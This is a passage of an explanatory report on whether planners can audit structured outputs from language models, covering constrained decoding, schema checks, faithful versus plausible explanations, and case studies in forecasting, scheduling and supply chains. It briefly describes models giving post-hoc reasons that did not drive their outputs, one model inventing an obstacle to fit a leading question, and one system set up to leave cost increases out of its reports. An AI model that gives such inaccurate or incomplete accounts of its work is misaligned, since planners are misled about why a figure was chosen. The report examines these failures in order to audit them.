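# Can planners inspect and audit structured outputs written by language models?

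## What a planner needs to check in a model's output

A large language model is a program that generates text. With some set-up, it can also generate data that other software reads, such as a demand forecast, a staff schedule, a budget allocation or a scenario file for a flood exercise. These are structured outputs, meaning that they have fixed fields that hold values of a fixed type. A planner is anyone who makes or approves plans, whether for a retailer, a bus network, a city or an emergency service. The planner has to accept the output, change it or send it back, usually without reading code and with no view of the model's internals. The planner sees the output and, often, a self-explanation, which is a reason the model wrote for its own output.

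Demand forecasting gives a simple example. Software computes a statistical forecast, the baseline, and a person then adjusts it for things the sales history doesn't contain, such as a promotion. This is ordinary practice. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, calls such adjustments the most frequent form of judgmental forecasting. Planners don't always write down what they did, though, and *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists undocumented interventions next to bias and overreaction among the known troubles with manual adjustment. Now suppose a language model does the adjusting, and for one product in one week it returns this record:

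```json
{
  "week": "2026-W32",
  "baseline_units": 1000,
  "adjustment_pct": 25,
  "reason": "promotion",
  "evidence": "promotion calendar, week 32",
  "final_units": 1250
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. A busy planner could approve the record in ten seconds. Whether that would be wise depends on four questions:

1. Is the record well formed?
2. Is the figure sound?
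3. Can someone else trace the change?
4. Did the stated reason determine the figure?

A "yes" to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a "yes" to the next. How the record came to be on the screen helps explain why.

### How a model writes a record

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, numbers and punctuation. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. The record above is therefore written from left to right, starting with the opening brace and reaching 1250 near the end. Unless the developers hand the arithmetic to ordinary code, no separate step multiplies 1,000 by 1.25, and the final figure is a likely continuation of the text before it, like everything else in the record.

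Without constraints, a model may drop a bracket or write "twenty-five" where the next program needs a number. Developers therefore supply a schema, a specification of which fields the output must have and what type of value each may hold, and the software can enforce it as the model writes. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes this procedure, known as constrained decoding. The system first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are legal. After every token, it determines which tokens could legally come next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a simple JSON object, where only a quotation mark (to start a field name) or a closing brace (for an empty object) may follow the opening brace. If the schema has required fields,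 only the quotation mark is allowed.

The step has a compact formula, which Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, writes in essentially this form:

$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{\sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)}$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ at step $t$, and $V_t$ is the set of tokens that the schema allows at that step. The bracketed term is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and the denominator rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose the record needs a value for the adjustment, and the model assigns 0.5 to "25", 0.2 to "40" and 0.3 to various words. The mask removes the words, and the probabilities of the two numbers rise to about 0.71 and 0.29. 25 is still two and a half times as likely as 40, because the mask contains no information about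 promotions that could change their relative probabilities. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the guarantee covers only what the decoder can emit and that the model's preferences stay the same.

Thoughtworks' *Structured output from LLMs* (2024, updated April 2026) reports that all major model providers now offer structured output, though they support different parts of the schema language. Suppose a company wants no adjustment above 50%. OpenAI lets a schema set a maximum for a number (*Structured Outputs*, current documentation), but Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numerical limits as unsupported, so there the company needs a separate check. Despite the guarantee, the output may also not match the schema if the model refuses the request or hits its length limit partway through the record.

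A planner also needs to check the order of the fields, because the model writes each value with the earlier fields already in its context. OpenAI produces fields in the order of the schema, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes the same behaviour. Anthropic puts required fields first and optional ones after. In the example, 25 comes before "promotion", so the word "promotion" in the reason field cannot have influenced the 25. The promotion itself still could have, if the calendar was in the input. Moving the reason to the top would prove little about whether it influenced the figure, because many models write out reasoning before the record begins, and the figure may be settled there. Anthropic does not apply the grammar to that reasoning. Field names also influence the values, since, as Le points out, the name is part of the text that conditions the value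 after it. A required field named "reason" will therefore contain a reason, whatever produced the 25.

### Where the four questions come apart

If the last line of the record were changed from 1250 to 1520, the record would still satisfy the schema, because 1520 is also a number. Droettboom (2023), in *Understanding JSON Schema*, explains that a schema is itself data and cannot contain arbitrary code, so it cannot express some relationships between fields. Complex formats therefore tend to need a structural check and then a semantic check written in a general-purpose programming language. For this record, the semantic check takes one line of code, which tests whether 1,000 × 1.25 equals the final figure.

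Schema validation is even less able to check a record against the calendar. *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), requires a validation rule to accept or reject a record using only the schema and the record itself, so the rule cannot look up week 32. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a record can therefore conform to its schema and still be false. Even if the sum is right and the promotion is real, someone has to judge whether 25% is a sensible uplift for this product. They can compare it with past promotions and, later, with the week's actual sales.

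Even if the forecast of 1,250 turns out to be close to what the shop sells, the planner still needs a revision trace, the ordered log of all changes that turned the baseline into the final figure. If the system stored only the final number and overwrote the baseline, nobody can show how the forecast came about. When marketing moves the promotion to week 33, the planner doesn't know how many units to take back out of the forecast.

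A complete trace can still give the wrong reason for a forecast. Suppose the trace lists the baseline, a 25% increase, and a promotion as the reason, and the calendar does list that promotion. If the model's input also contained an email in which a sales director hoped for 1,250 units, the model may have derived the 25% from the email and written "promotion" because that field usually contains one. The trace would be identical in either case. To find out which happened, someone has to run a counterfactual test, which means running the model again with a fact changed, for instance with the promotion deleted from the calendar, and checking whether the forecast is still 1,250.

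Research on citations has run into the same problem. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) study models that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) still centers on this distinction. In the 2024 paper's example, a model answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital and cites a document that says so. The model may have drawn on the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and attached a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The reader sees identical text in both cases. The promotion calendar in our earlier example is also a citation of this kind, so a planner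 who opens it and finds the promotion has confirmed only that the citation is correct.

A figure can also be wrong when the stated reason is the one that determined it. For example, the model may have raised the forecast because of a promotion it misread, which belongs to week 23. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an incorrect prediction can have a faithful explanation. This is a fairly lucky error for a planner, because checking the stated reason exposes the mistake.

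For a single record, what determined the figure may not matter much if the figure is sound. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, and a planner can do that here by checking the calendar and past promotions, regardless of where the 25% came from. This works less well with four hundred records a week, when planners use the stated reasons to decide which records to check again. It also fails when marketing cancels the promotion and everyone expects the forecast to drop by 250 units. If the email determined the figure, a new run will return 1,250 again, possibly with a new reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

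### Interpretable, auditable, plausible, faithful

An output is interpretable if its intended reader can understand what it says and the grounds for it. For example, "2026-W32" is clear to a demand planner but may mean nothing to a city councillor. Usage varies a good deal in the literature. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing and complain that the field has no standard terms.

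An output is auditable if a third party can use records to reconstruct and check how it was produced. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditability from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it works). They argue that an auditor with documentation, traceable data and access to logs can assess a system against a standard even if it is neither transparent nor explainable, although both properties make the job easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term in much the same sense for AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions on their own), where authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did.

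*Auditable Agents* (2026) breaks the auditor's task into five questions, and they fit the example well:

- What happened? The forecast went from 1,000 to 1,250.
- In what context? A certain model version, with a certain calendar file in its input.
- Did it comply? Perhaps company policy requires a manager's approval above 20%.
- Who was responsible? The model, the planner who accepted the record, or the team that set up the system.
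- Can the auditor trust the evidence? Only if nobody could have edited the log afterwards.

An auditor could answer all five and still not know whether the promotion produced the 25%.

The last two terms apply to explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg take this distinction from earlier work, and argue that many researchers blur it and that the confusion is dangerous. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, and in a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that plausibility doesn't depend on the model being right either. For example, "promotion" is a very plausible reason for a 25% rise, but a faithful reason might have been "the sales director's email mentions 1,250", which a planner would probably reject on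 sight.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. Developers could attach a second component to a model and train that component on explanations written by people. Its text would sound right, but nothing would tie it to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

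Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would need to know already how the model reached its output, and then they would not need the explanation. Asking planners whether the reasons "seem right" therefore measures plausibility, however many planners are asked. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict test eventually. They want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. For example, a forecasting model's explanations might be faithful enough for promotions but not for public holidays.

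### Who can check what

An engineer who doubts the word "promotion" can rerun the model with an altered calendar, read the code that assembled the input (and find the email), or examine the model's internal computations. The planner typically has only the record and the sentence. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, written self-explanations appeal to readers in this position because methods for examining a model's internals require advanced expertise, whereas anyone can read a sentence, and ordinary language gives a strong impression of transparency.

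They also observe that expertise changes what a reader finds plausible, so a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in an explanation that convinces a layperson. Similarly, a planner with twenty years' experience of promotions will know that 25% is too much for washing powder, but not whether the promotion was what changed the number. The planner's expertise therefore helps in judging whether the figure is sound, but hardly at all in judging where the reason came from.

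Case studies of planning systems show whether a working system can keep a trace that a planner can follow. Format checks show whether a record is well formed, simple code verifies the arithmetic, and audit records show who or what changed the forecast, and when. Direct evidence on whether the stated reason determined the figure comes from tests on the model itself. In these tests, researchers change facts in the input, edit the step-by-step text that the model writes before its answer, or alter its internal state, and then see whether the output changes.

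Researchers use training experiments to find out whether models can learn to give better reasons, for instance from documented adjustments. These are recorded changes to a baseline, each with its size, scope, stated reason and supporting evidence. The new reasons may look better without being more faithful, so checking for success requires repeating the same tests on the trained model.

Studies with people test a separate question, whether a planner who reads the explanation catches the 1520. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this utility and lists it as a third quality beside plausibility and faithfulness. Utility can't replace either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using the tool would make better decisions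 because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

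## Case studies of planning systems that show their changes

In the promotion example, the model wrote the whole record, including the baseline, the reason and the total, but developers can take much of that work away from it. In one design, the model can change a forecast only through a few logged operations, which leave the baseline unchanged. In another, a solver computes the plan, or finds why a plan is impossible, and the model only translates between the solver's notation and ordinary language. Companies and research groups have described both kinds of system in enough detail to show which parts of the systems' explanations a planner can rely on.

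### Edits to a protected baseline

The travel company Trip.com built a system of the first kind for forecasting ticket sales, and describes it in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*. TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google, first computes a baseline from past sales. A language model agent then looks up holidays, earlier sales and notes on past forecasts, and decides whether the baseline needs changing.

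The agent works on a table with four columns, for the date, actual sales, the baseline and the final forecast. It may write only in the last one. In this format, the promotion example might look like this after the adjustment:

| Week | Actual sales | Baseline | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 985 | | |
| 32 | | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| 33 | | 1,040 | 1,040 |

When marketing moves the promotion to week 33, the planner copies 1,000 back into week 32 and applies the 25% to week 33, which gives 1,300.

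The paper calls the table and its records a workspace, and writes its state at step $t$ as

$$W_t = (X_{1:T},\; F_{\text{base}},\; F_t,\; E_t,\; A_t)$$

$X_{1:T}$ is the sales history up to day $T$, $F_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline, and $F_t$ is the current forecast. $E_t$ holds the evidence the agent has collected, and $A_t$ lists its actions so far. The history and the baseline never change. At the start, $F_0$ equals the baseline, and $E_0$ and $A_0$ are empty. At each step, the agent can call a tool, which adds to the evidence, or revise the forecast. When the agent stops or runs out of steps, the system returns the final forecast and the list of actions, which is called the revision trace.

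The agent has four ways to revise a forecast:

| Action | Effect | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Initialize | Copies the baseline into the final column | Starting a session |
| Range transform | Multiplies, adds to or caps the values over a range of dates | A holiday, promotion or disruption |
| Point override | Replaces the values on selected dates | A peak, or a figure that someone has specified |
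| Revisions merge | Applies a list of revisions prepared earlier | A long forecast with several events |

Software checks each action before carrying it out. It rejects any that would alter past sales, overwrite the baseline or reach beyond the forecast period, and it may also reject repeated or conflicting edits. None of these rules limits the size of a change, so an edit that multiplied a week's forecast sales by ten would pass. A point override on every date would have much the same effect as replacing the forecast with an arbitrary sequence of numbers, which the agent cannot do, according to the paper.

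Before a piece of evidence can change the forecast, the agent turns it into a structured proposal. The proposal lists the event, the dates it affects, the expected direction of the change, its size if known, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence. The agent's instructions rank lessons from earlier forecasts with known outcomes first, sales from the same period in past years lower, and the user's instructions last. On the scale for single events, a confidence of 0.9 means two strong pieces of evidence agree, and 0.3 means a user's instruction is the only evidence for the change.

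These last rules are in the prompt, along with an instruction for the agent to reread its log for empty evidence fields and implausible changes. So the model checks its own evidence, while ordinary code checks the dates.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) applies a similar idea to predicting events. Forecasting agents usually gather reports, weigh them in prose and then state a probability, so it is unclear how they reached that number. In the paper's method, a quantitative model first supplies a base probability. The agent then updates it factor by factor, and the report records both stages.

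### One holiday on one air route

Trip.com tested its system on daily ticket sales for a popular domestic route in China whose sales drop by more than half over the Spring Festival. The test covered 1 to 23 February 2026, and the last nine days were the official holiday. The team compared the system with TimesFM on its own, which had no holiday information, and with Prophet, an open-source forecasting program that they fitted with holiday dates.

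The main measure was the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average of each day's error as a percentage of that day's actual sales. The team also reported the average error in units, but a unit does not equal one ticket because they had rescaled the sales figures to keep them confidential.

| System | Holiday MAPE | Holiday error in units | MAPE over all 23 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip.com's agent | 32.84% | 101.59 | 22.33% |
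| Prophet | 155.95% | 507.28 | 82.66% |
| TimesFM alone | 262.76% | 857.28 | 131.06% |

MAPE gives large errors to forecasts that miss a drop in sales. A forecast of 900 for a day that sells 300 has an error of 200%, while a forecast of zero has an error of only 100%. Here the errors in units differ by about the same proportions as the percentage errors, so the choice of measure didn't create the gap.

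The revision trace shows that the improvement came from two point overrides by the agent. For 9 to 14 February, the agent entered the sales from 22 to 27 January 2025, the matching days before the previous Spring Festival. For the holiday, it used the sales from the 2025 holiday. Together, the overrides replaced the baseline forecast with last year's sales on 15 of the 23 days. The record of each override lists the reference dates, the figures retrieved and a confidence of 0.8.

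A planner could check these records against the sales database in a few minutes and would find that one of the nine forecasts has no source. The 2026 holiday lasted nine days and the 2025 holiday only eight, and the record has only eight reference dates. The position of the extra day also matters. New Year's Eve, described in the record as the low point of the holiday, was the first day of the 2025 holiday but the second day of the 2026 one. Copying the figures across from the first day onwards would put the low point a day early. Trip.com published the records in condensed form, so the full log may include the missing details.

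The case study leaves out an important comparison between the language model and a short script, which could also have copied last year's holiday sales and, on this evidence, might have done just as well. The TimesFM figure is also a weak benchmark, since it mostly reflects the lack of a calendar.

A test on one route also can't show how well the method works elsewhere. On this route, 2025 happened to be a good guide to 2026. If a new railway line had opened in between, the same procedure could have produced a bad forecast with an equally tidy trace. No planners took part, so there is no evidence that anyone would have read the records or noticed the missing ninth day. The paper says it emphasizes system design over large-scale benchmarking.

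A second test on the same route covered 126 days and four holidays. The system assigned each holiday to a separate run of the model. Each run could read the workspace but not edit it, and the system then merged the proposed revisions. Its MAPE over the whole period was 18.91%, against 27.3% for Prophet. But its average error in units was slightly larger than Prophet's (185.7 against 182.9), so its advantage came mainly from the holidays.

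The traces from this test are easy to check with a calculator. For the Qingming festival in April, the agent multiplied the baseline by 0.65, the ratio of sales on the same date in 2025 (849.8) to the average on nearby working days (1,307.7). But it changed only the last of the three holiday days, which probably helps explain why it barely beat Prophet on that holiday (28.68% against 31.4%).

For the Spring Festival, the agent again started from the 2025 figures, but this time it scaled them to allow for the difference in normal sales between the two years. The error for the holiday was 29.79%. Neither published record explains why the agent scaled the figures for the same nine days in one run but not in the other.

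A protected baseline also lets planners check later whether an adjustment helped. Once actual sales are known, the Trip.com system compares them with both the baseline and the revised forecast, and stores the result for future sessions. In a small trial over three ordinary weeks in January, access to these stored results made the second week's forecast slightly worse (an error of 13.15% instead of 12.35%) and the third week's better (5.23% instead of 7.96%). Two comparisons are too few to say whether the memory works. When a revision has increased the error, the system asks the model to write a one-sentence lesson, which is the model's own interpretation of the measured increase.

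### Conflicts computed by a solver

A planner reviewing a schedule or allocation may also want to know why something is missing, such as a delivery on Tuesday. Often the rules don't allow it, and a solver can establish this by testing which combinations are possible.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to answer such questions in a chat. A planning program searches for plans and works out which goals conflict. Several instances of a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, handle the conversation. One translates the user's question into a formal query, another turns the formal answer into a sentence, and a third suggests questions to ask.

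Their example is a parent's afternoon with three goals: shopping (S), cooking dinner (C) and taking the children to a match (M). The planning program can find a plan for some combinations only:

| Goals | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|
| Any one goal | Yes |
| S and C | Yes |
| S and M | Yes |
| C and M | No |
| S, C and M | No |

The system looks for minimal unsolvable subsets. These are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for every smaller selection from the set. The pair {C, M} is one. The full set {S, C, M} isn't, because {C, M} is still impossible after the shopping goal is removed. The system also computes minimal correction sets, which are the smallest sets of goals to drop so that the rest become achievable. In this example they are {C} and {M}, since dropping either goal resolves the conflict.

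Suppose the current plan includes the shopping and the match, and the parent asks why dinner isn't in it. The system computes

$$\mathcal{E}(Q) = \min_{\subseteq}\,\{\,K \setminus Q \;:\; K \text{ is a minimal unsolvable subset},\; K \subseteq G_{\text{true}} \cup Q\,\}$$

$Q$ is the set of goals in the question, here {C}, and $G_{\text{true}}$ is the set of goals that the current plan achieves, here {S, M}. The formula selects the conflicts that involve only goals from these two sets, then removes the goals in $Q$ from each conflict. The symbol $\min_{\subseteq}$ means that the system discards any result that contains a smaller one. The only conflict is {C, M}, and removing C leaves {M}. The model can then write that dinner conflicts with the match.

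The answer depends on the current plan. If the plan included only the shopping, {S, C} would contain no conflict, so the result would be empty and the parent could add dinner without giving anything up. To answer "How can I cook dinner?", the system uses the correction sets instead. It ignores the set that drops dinner, which leaves {M}, so the parent would have to cancel the match.

The parent decides whether that is worth it. If the match is worth 3 points, dinner 2 and shopping 1, the best choice is the match and the shopping, for a total of 4, but the solver doesn't have these values. The conflict {C, M} also contains no times of day. If the chat adds that both activities are in the evening, that detail comes from the language model. It is true in this case, but the solver's answer doesn't guarantee it.

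Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system with 131 lay people recruited online. Each had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities, with 224 conflicts between them, and earned a bonus based on the total value of the activities in the plan. One group of 66 used the chat, while the other 65 picked questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates. Both groups used the same solver, so the study compared two ways of asking it questions.

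The two groups produced about equally good plans. Out of a maximum of 27 points, the chat group averaged 20.8 and the template group 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ten people in the chat group and nine in the template group reached the maximum. The chat group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Its members also tended to score higher the more questions they asked (a correlation of 0.33), which was not the case in the template group. Asking questions in the chat may have helped them score higher, or keener participants may have asked more questions. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found that conflict explanations were better than none.

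The researchers checked 100 of the chat group's questions by hand and found that the model had translated 91 correctly. In some of the failures, it asked for unnecessary clarification. In others, it treated a new question as a follow-up and let the explanation-writing model answer without consulting the solver. The second error is worse for a planner because the answer looks like the others even though no solver computed it. As one safeguard, whenever the system does consult the solver, it first shows the user how it interpreted the question.

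The study did not measure whether the final sentences matched the solver's answers. The researchers also switched off the component that turns a new wish into a formal goal, so that everyone had the same task.

### Why not read the reason off the schedule?

In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) compared computing conflicts, which takes time, with looking at the finished schedule and noting what stands in the way, which may seem simpler. The test schedule had three radar satellites, ten requests for images and one ground station in Svalbard. The solver scheduled one request. Two more were possible but would have displaced more valuable work, and seven were impossible.

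For each impossible request, Khan's method forces it into the schedule and then removes the rules one at a time. The method restores a rule if removing it makes the schedule possible, and otherwise leaves it out. The remaining rules are a minimal set that together block the request. The seven explanations cited 15 rules in all, and each rule passed a check that it was necessary. When Khan changed the conditions named in the explanations and ran the solver again, all seven requests could be scheduled.

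The alternative was a simple procedure, without a language model, that inspected the finished schedule and reported the obstacles for the most promising satellite pass. For two of the seven requests, it reported both a lack of storage and a missing ground contact, although only the lack of storage blocked them. An operator might have paid for extra contact time that would not have helped.

Three other requests failed both because one type of satellite could not reach the ground station and because the other type had only 1.6 GB free for a 1.8 GB image. Each time, the procedure found only the first cause, so an operator would have learned of one remedy and missed the other, which might have been cheaper.

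Khan designed this single test case to contain such conflicts, so we can infer little about ordinary schedules from the error rates. No operators took part. The case does show how a reason can cite a real feature of the schedule that has no bearing on the decision.

### Two supply chains

Microsoft uses language models in its cloud supply chain. Internal groups request servers for the company's datacenters, and a supply chain team combines the requests into a demand plan for roughly the next year. Planners and executives review changes to the plan every month. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares versions of the plan and writes an email listing each change, who made it and what led to it. The email also flags possible errors for the planners to review. Three of the chapter's four authors work at Microsoft.

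According to the chapter, an analysis that used to take about a week now takes minutes. The chapter gives no separate figure for how often the reasons in the emails are right. Suppose the plan for one region falls from 1,000 servers to 800. A change log can show who entered the change, but the cause can be harder to establish. The chapter mentions two possible causes, a more efficient generation of hardware and customers who need less. If both happened in the same month, someone has to work out how many of the 200 servers each accounts for. The chapter says only that the model identifies the reason automatically.

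A second tool answers questions about the fulfillment plan, which assigns servers to datacenters. A planner might ask what it would cost to install some servers a week earlier. The model translates the question into a small change to the solver's rules, the solver computes a new plan, and the model reports the difference in cost.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues report about 90% accuracy on sets of test questions, some deliberately ungrammatical or unusual. They estimate that the tool saves planners around 23% of the time they spend investigating the plan, but don't explain how they arrived at this figure. They also quote planners who are pleased with it. They say the tool gives faster answers without any loss of accuracy, but don't compare it with the engineers who used to answer these questions.

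The other supply chain belongs to a retailer with stores across the United States, whose goods take 14 to 20 weeks to arrive from overseas. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a system in which a solver decides how much stock to move between distribution centers, and language models write up the result. Analysts get details about single items, while executives get a summary by region. In the test, Venkatachalam imposed a shortage on one of five centers. The solver moved 294 units to it from the other four, and the report listed savings of $394,734.

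The savings are measured against a simulation in which nobody moves any stock. They come to about $1,340 per unit moved and depend heavily on the model's penalty for running out of stock. The report's instructions are also to include savings only where the simulated cost was higher without transfers than with them, so if a transfer raised costs in some week, the report would omit the increase.

The instructions also shape the reasons given in the report. They require the model to explain how the transfers resolved the shortage and to link the shortage to high demand or high forecasts. The report attributes the shortage to high demand, although Venkatachalam had created it for the test. He may have done so by raising the demand figures, but the instructions required that kind of explanation whatever the cause.

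The report also projects a shortfall of 1,141 units by week 38 but says that 294 units brought the center back to a healthy level, which leaves 847 units unaccounted for. Other data may explain the difference, but a planner who had only the summary would need to ask. The paper calls the system explainable but reports no test with planners, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed the gap.

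### What holds by construction

Some of the statements in these explanations are true because of how the software works. If the Trip.com log contains a multiplication by 0.65 on 6 April, the software carried out that multiplication, whatever the model was doing at the time. Similarly, if a solver correctly reports that dinner and the match conflict, no plan can include both under the rules it was given. The rest of each explanation depends on the model:

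| System | True by construction | The model's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Trip.com forecasts | Which values changed, and by how much | Why the event called for a change of that size |
| Chat about the parent's afternoon | Which goals cannot go together | What the user was asking, and any details beyond the conflict |
| Microsoft's demand report | The difference between two plans, if ordinary code computes it | The cause of the difference, unless someone logged it |
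| Inventory balancing | The transfers, and their cost under the chosen penalties | Why the shortage arose, and whether the transfers ended it |

The solver's guarantee covers only the rules as entered. People wrote the rules in the satellite and family examples, but a language model that writes them from a description can get them wrong. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested three models that wrote programs for solvers. A manual audit of 750 cases of the most common type of wrong result found that every one came from a mistranslation of the problem rather than a solver error. In 38% of them, the model had silently dropped one or two constraints.

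The model can also lose information on the way back. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) measured this for university degree plans and project schedules in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*. In one example, a student asks why Programming Fundamentals isn't in semester 4, which is a spring semester. Two later courses require it and run only in spring, so the student couldn't take them before semester 6. A compulsory operating systems course requires one of those two and runs only in autumn, so it would fall in semester 7 of a six-semester degree.

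The solver returned the eight reasons that make up this chain. When GPT-4o received them as a plain list, its explanation mentioned only three and left out the compulsory autumn course that makes semester 4 too late. On average, explanations written from a list included 64% of the solver's reasons for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. When the researchers also told the model which reasons were connected, the figures rose to 84% and 85%. With fewer than five reasons, a plain list was enough. These percentages reflect omissions but not any reasons the model may have added, and the researchers have not yet tested the explanations on students.

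The researchers also tested the model without the solver's reasons, giving it only the plan and the course data. They asked why the same course wasn't in semester 3, where it would have fitted equally well. The solver found no conflict, but the model's answer was that the move would break the prerequisites of other courses. This obstacle was made up, in line with the question's false suggestion that there must be one.

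The Trip.com design leaves open how the model chooses the multiplier. For New Year's Day, the record lists sales of 807.6 on the 2025 holiday and 1,336.5 on the next working day, a ratio of about 0.60, and the agent multiplied the baseline by 0.60. The developers could have used ordinary code to compute the ratio, leaving the model to choose only the dates. Instead, the model wrote both the evidence and the multiplier. Since the two match, the ratio plausibly determined the multiplier, but someone would have to change the 807.6 and run the system again to find out.

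## What format checks and audit logs can establish

Restaurant orders make it easy to measure how often a validly formatted record is also correct, because each order has one right answer. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) used hand-written templates to generate 300 orders for a menu of seven items, each with its correct record. Some orders were plain, while others contained a complication, such as an allergy, a topping the kitchen doesn't offer, or a change to only one of two dishes. A model had to turn each order into a JSON record and mark the order as accepted, unclear or rejected for safety.

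Four open models processed every order twice. The first time, the prompt contained the schema and an instruction to return only JSON. The second time, the provider's software also enforced the schema. Ordinary code then compared each record with the correct one. A record counted as right only if the status, items, quantities, sizes, changes and any allergy or diet the customer mentioned all matched. In each cell below, the first figure is for the prompt alone and the second is for the prompt plus enforcement.

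| Model | Valid format | Right content | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

An unsafe acceptance is an order that the model accepted although the kitchen couldn't or shouldn't make it, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Enforcing the schema somewhat reduced unsafe acceptances by the two smallest models. It also made every record valid but hardly changed how many had the right content. The differences in content were not statistically significant for the first three models, and Gemma improved to 2%.

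One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado. With the schema enforced, Qwen3 wrote a quantity of 2, with avocado. It also accepted another customer's order for a burger with pineapple, which isn't on the menu. A stricter schema could prevent the model from writing "pineapple" by listing the permitted toppings. But the model could then choose only from that list, and it might write a topping that the customer never mentioned.

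Some of these failures are less serious than they look. With the schema enforced, gpt-oss-120b chose the wrong status for only 4 of the 300 orders. It failed 19 of the 30 orders that conflicted with a diet, so in at least 15 of those 19 it correctly stopped the order but got another part of the record wrong. Li warns against treating the rates as estimates for real restaurants because the test used one prompt and a tiny menu.

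Stronger models show the same gap. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema to fill in. GPT-5.4 came first overall. In averages weighted toward complex records, 99.3% of its records satisfied the schema and 79.8% of the values in them were right, but only 46.9% of its records were right in every field. The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong where the answer is "American". Interfaze-Beta, a model from the researchers' own company, came sixth.

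Plans with several steps leave more room for mistakes that pass a format check. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 233 disaster-response tasks. The models received descriptions of 26 software tools for jobs such as forecasting rain or predicting flood depth. For each task, the model had to write a workflow that listed the tools in order, with each tool's inputs and the earlier steps that produced them. The best combination of model and prompting method matched the experts' workflow on 73.4% of the tasks. The main problem was choosing the wrong tool from several similar ones, such as object detectors for fog and for low light.

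A follow-up paper, *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), distinguishes structural validity from planning correctness. A workflow is structurally valid if its steps fit together according to the tools' declared interfaces. It is correct if it also uses the right tools and sends the right information to each. In the paper's example, a plan sends a landslide tool a map of detected objects instead of the image it should receive from an earlier step. The plan is incorrect but still structurally valid, because the map satisfies the tool's interface.

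The team had two smaller models write many candidate workflows for each of 183 tasks, used software to discard the invalid ones, and selected the most frequent workflow among the rest. Across eleven set-ups, this produced 2,013 selections. The validity check changed 16 of them, correcting six and introducing no errors, so it was worth running. But 616 of the selected workflows, about 31%, still differed from the experts' version, and all of them had passed the check. Some differences could be harmless, so the researchers examined 60 cases in which a correct workflow had been available but was not selected. In 57 of them, the selected workflow had a real mistake in its choice of tools or its flow of information.

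### Checks against domain rules

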